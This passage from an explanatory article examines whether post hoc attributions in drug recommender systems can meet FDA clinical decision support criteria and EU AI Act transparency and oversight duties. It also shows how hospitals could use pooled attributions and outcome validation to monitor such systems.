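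1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It works with medical information about the patient or from sources such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's judgment without replacing or directing it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

A program that fails one of these criteria can still be sold, but the FDA treats it as a device. The guidance isn't binding, although the criteria come from a law.

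A recommender that uses diagnoses and prescriptions would meet the first criterion. For the second, the FDA expects reference information to be independently verified and supported by evidence. It would be hard to argue that a graph like DSSDDI's meets this standard, because its source database mixes clinical reports with experiments on cancer cells. Both interaction notices and prioritized lists of treatments are acceptable under the guidance for the third criterion.

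The fourth criterion matters most here. The FDA recommends that the maker identify the inputs and describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it was developed on and how it performed in clinical studies. The output for each patient should include relevant facts and point out missing or unexpected data. Software that warns of interactions should link to a trusted, current source. The first and last parts of the display above would follow much of this guidance without any attribution.

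In one of the FDA's examples, a program that ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies can pass if it shows the basis of the ranking, the studies that best match the patient, and the warnings on the drugs' labels. In another, a similar program for depression fails because it doesn't provide the full studies, show which ones match the patient, or list the warnings.

The example closest to a neural recommender is a program trained on 100,000 cases that suggests what to do after a mammogram. It fails because the doctor can't tell which information it uses, has too few details about the data to judge whether the results apply to her patients, and can't find out the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". A tested attribution could plausibly supply the key variables, but it wouldn't fix the other two problems.

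It's unsettled whether the FDA would accept a post hoc attribution as part of the basis for a recommendation. The guidance contains no test of whether an explanation matches how the model produced the recommendation, so a maker might satisfy a reader with a plausible but inaccurate explanation, and the doctor would then be reviewing the wrong basis. If the model was trained on past prescriptions, part of the basis is what other doctors used to prescribe, and there may be no clinical study for the doctor to read.

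An explanation is little help if the decision is urgent. The FDA considers that a professional then has too little time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that people under time pressure are more prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. A doctor treating gout can usually take a few minutes to read an explanation. But many published recommenders learn from intensive-care records, and some decisions in intensive care can't wait. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't clarified when a decision counts as time-critical.

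### What the EU AI Act asks for

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 apply to high-risk systems. A drug recommender will generally be high-risk if it counts as a medical device and an outside body has to assess it before sale. Four of the Act's articles are relevant to explanation.

| Article | What it requires | Could a post hoc attribution meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | The hospital must be able to interpret the output and must get instructions that cover accuracy, limits and risks | In part. It could help with interpretation, but it says nothing about accuracy |
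| 14, human oversight | The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias and reject its output | Only if it is faithful and helps them reject bad suggestions |
| 26, duties of the user | The hospital must assign competent people to oversee the system and must monitor it | No, though attributions from many patients could support the monitoring |
| 86, right to explanation | People affected by certain decisions can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were | Usually not needed, because the article covers a separate list of uses |

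None of these articles prescribes a method of explanation. In experiments, some explanations persuaded people without helping them catch errors, so a maker who relied on attributions to satisfy Article 14 ought to show that doctors reject more wrong suggestions with them than without them. Article 86 covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as emergency triage, and a recommender isn't on that list just because it is a medical device.

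The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules in Articles 13, 14 and 26 to August 2, 2028, for high-risk systems covered by product laws such as those on medical devices, and to December 2, 2027, for the uses in Annex III. Article 86 still applies from August 2, 2026, but the rules that define which systems are high-risk start only on the later dates.

A recommender's duties could still change, even with these dates set. By August 2, 2027, the European Commission must specify where other product laws already give equal protection, and it can then limit the transparency and oversight duties in Articles 13 and 14. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a plan to simplify the rules on medical devices, would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws. The 2026 regulation moved machinery to a part of that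 list where most of the Act doesn't apply directly. If medical devices were moved there too, the transparency and oversight duties would have to come from medical-device law instead.

A recommender already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. It's debatable whether retraining a model on new prescriptions without changing its architecture would count as a significant change.

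### Overseeing a prescription and overseeing the model

A doctor overseeing a prescription knows things about the patient that aren't in his record, and she can stop a bad suggestion before it does harm. But she oversees only that prescription, so she can't see whether the model makes the same mistake for hundreds of other people. A hospital or a regulator can, and attributions are probably more useful to them than to her.

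Suppose the hospital calculates, for each patient $i$, how much the edge between ibuprofen and warfarin adds to colchicine's lead over ibuprofen. It then averages these attributions within a group $g$ of patients:

$$\bar{\phi}(g) = \frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{i \in g} \phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the attribution for one patient and $|g|$ is the number of patients in the group. Say the average is +0.12 for 500 patients who take warfarin and +0.11 for 9,500 who don't. The doctor treating the man with gout sees +0.12 and finds it reasonable, because the patient takes warfarin. The averages, unlike any single display, show that the model marks ibuprofen down almost as much for everybody else, so it may be steering thousands of people away from a suitable drug.

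The hospital would still have to check the finding by comparing groups that are similar in other respects, because people on warfarin tend to be older and sicker than others. A more direct test would be to remove warfarin from each record, run the model again and see whether the effect of the edge changes. The hospital should also look at how the effect varies between patients, because opposite effects can cancel out in the average.

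Pooled attributions also let pharmacists review the interaction graph. If it had 448 edges, as in SafeDrug's data, they could rank the edges by average absolute effect and examine the top twenty. An edge that regularly raised atorvastatin's score for people already taking simvastatin would stand out as a likely error. Interactions missing from the graph have no attributions, so the hospital would also need to check the suggested drugs against a maintained database and count the dangerous combinations. A regulator could ask the maker for the same figures from several hospitals and after each update.

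The pharmacist works between these two levels. In *Evaluation of community pharmacists' knowledge and real-world practices in drug interaction management*, half of 356 pharmacists said they contact the prescriber when they find an interaction, and 62% named poor communication with prescribers as a barrier. A pharmacist who sees only the prescription for colchicine can't tell whether the doctor knew about the verapamil. In *From Prediction to Practice*, Finch (2026) advises teams using AI alerts in cancer care to record the prediction, the evidence for and against it, and why they followed or rejected it. For a recommender, the record should also include the list and the model version, because an update can change the ranking before anyone investigates.

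### Could validation replace explanation?

Doctors prescribed lithium for decades without knowing exactly how it works, because trials showed that it helped. One can argue that a recommender should be judged the same way. If it improved prescribing in a good trial, and the hospital keeps checking its results, a doctor wouldn't need to know which edges in the graph moved colchicine up the list. Validation measures the outcomes patients care about, and it can detect harm from an interaction that is missing from the graph. Relying on it also avoids the risk that a convincing but false explanation will make it harder for a doctor to reject a wrong suggestion.

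This is a strong argument against treating explanations as proof of safety, but the validation it relies on is mostly missing. In their review of interaction prediction, Hashir and colleagues classed only five of 238 studies as clinical studies, trials or cohorts, and found little testing on outside data or future patients. The recommenders described here were mostly scored on how well they matched past prescriptions, which doesn't show that patients did better. A drug trial also tests a fixed substance, whereas a maker can retrain a recommender every few months.

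Monitoring is also difficult. Finch describes a hypothetical audit of 300 alerts about the side effects of cancer treatment, of which 120 were worth acting on. The other 180 weren't necessarily all false alarms, because the care team's action may have prevented harm to some patients. In the same audit, 18 patients had serious side effects without any alert. That would be 2% if 900 patients had received no alert, but 0.2% if 9,000 had, so the hospital has to count everyone the system screened.

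Rare harms take a long time to show up. Suppose a fault in the ranking causes one additional serious bleed per 1,000 patients. The chance of seeing at least one such bleed among $n$ patients is

$$1 - 0.999^{\,n}$$

which reaches 95% only after about 3,000 patients. Even then, a single bleed would be hard to distinguish from those that happen anyway.

Validation measures how accurate a system is on average, but a doctor has to decide about one person. If the system is right for 90% of patients, she still needs some way to recognize the other 10%. This is the usual argument for explanation, but it doesn't mean she needs edge scores. The missing kidney test and the warning about verapamil would do more to show her that this patient might be an exception.

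Attributions may be more useful to the hospital as an early warning. If they reveal an error like the one with the two statins before the system goes live, pharmacists can correct the edge and check the affected suggestions from the first day, instead of waiting for muscle damage to appear in the outcome data.
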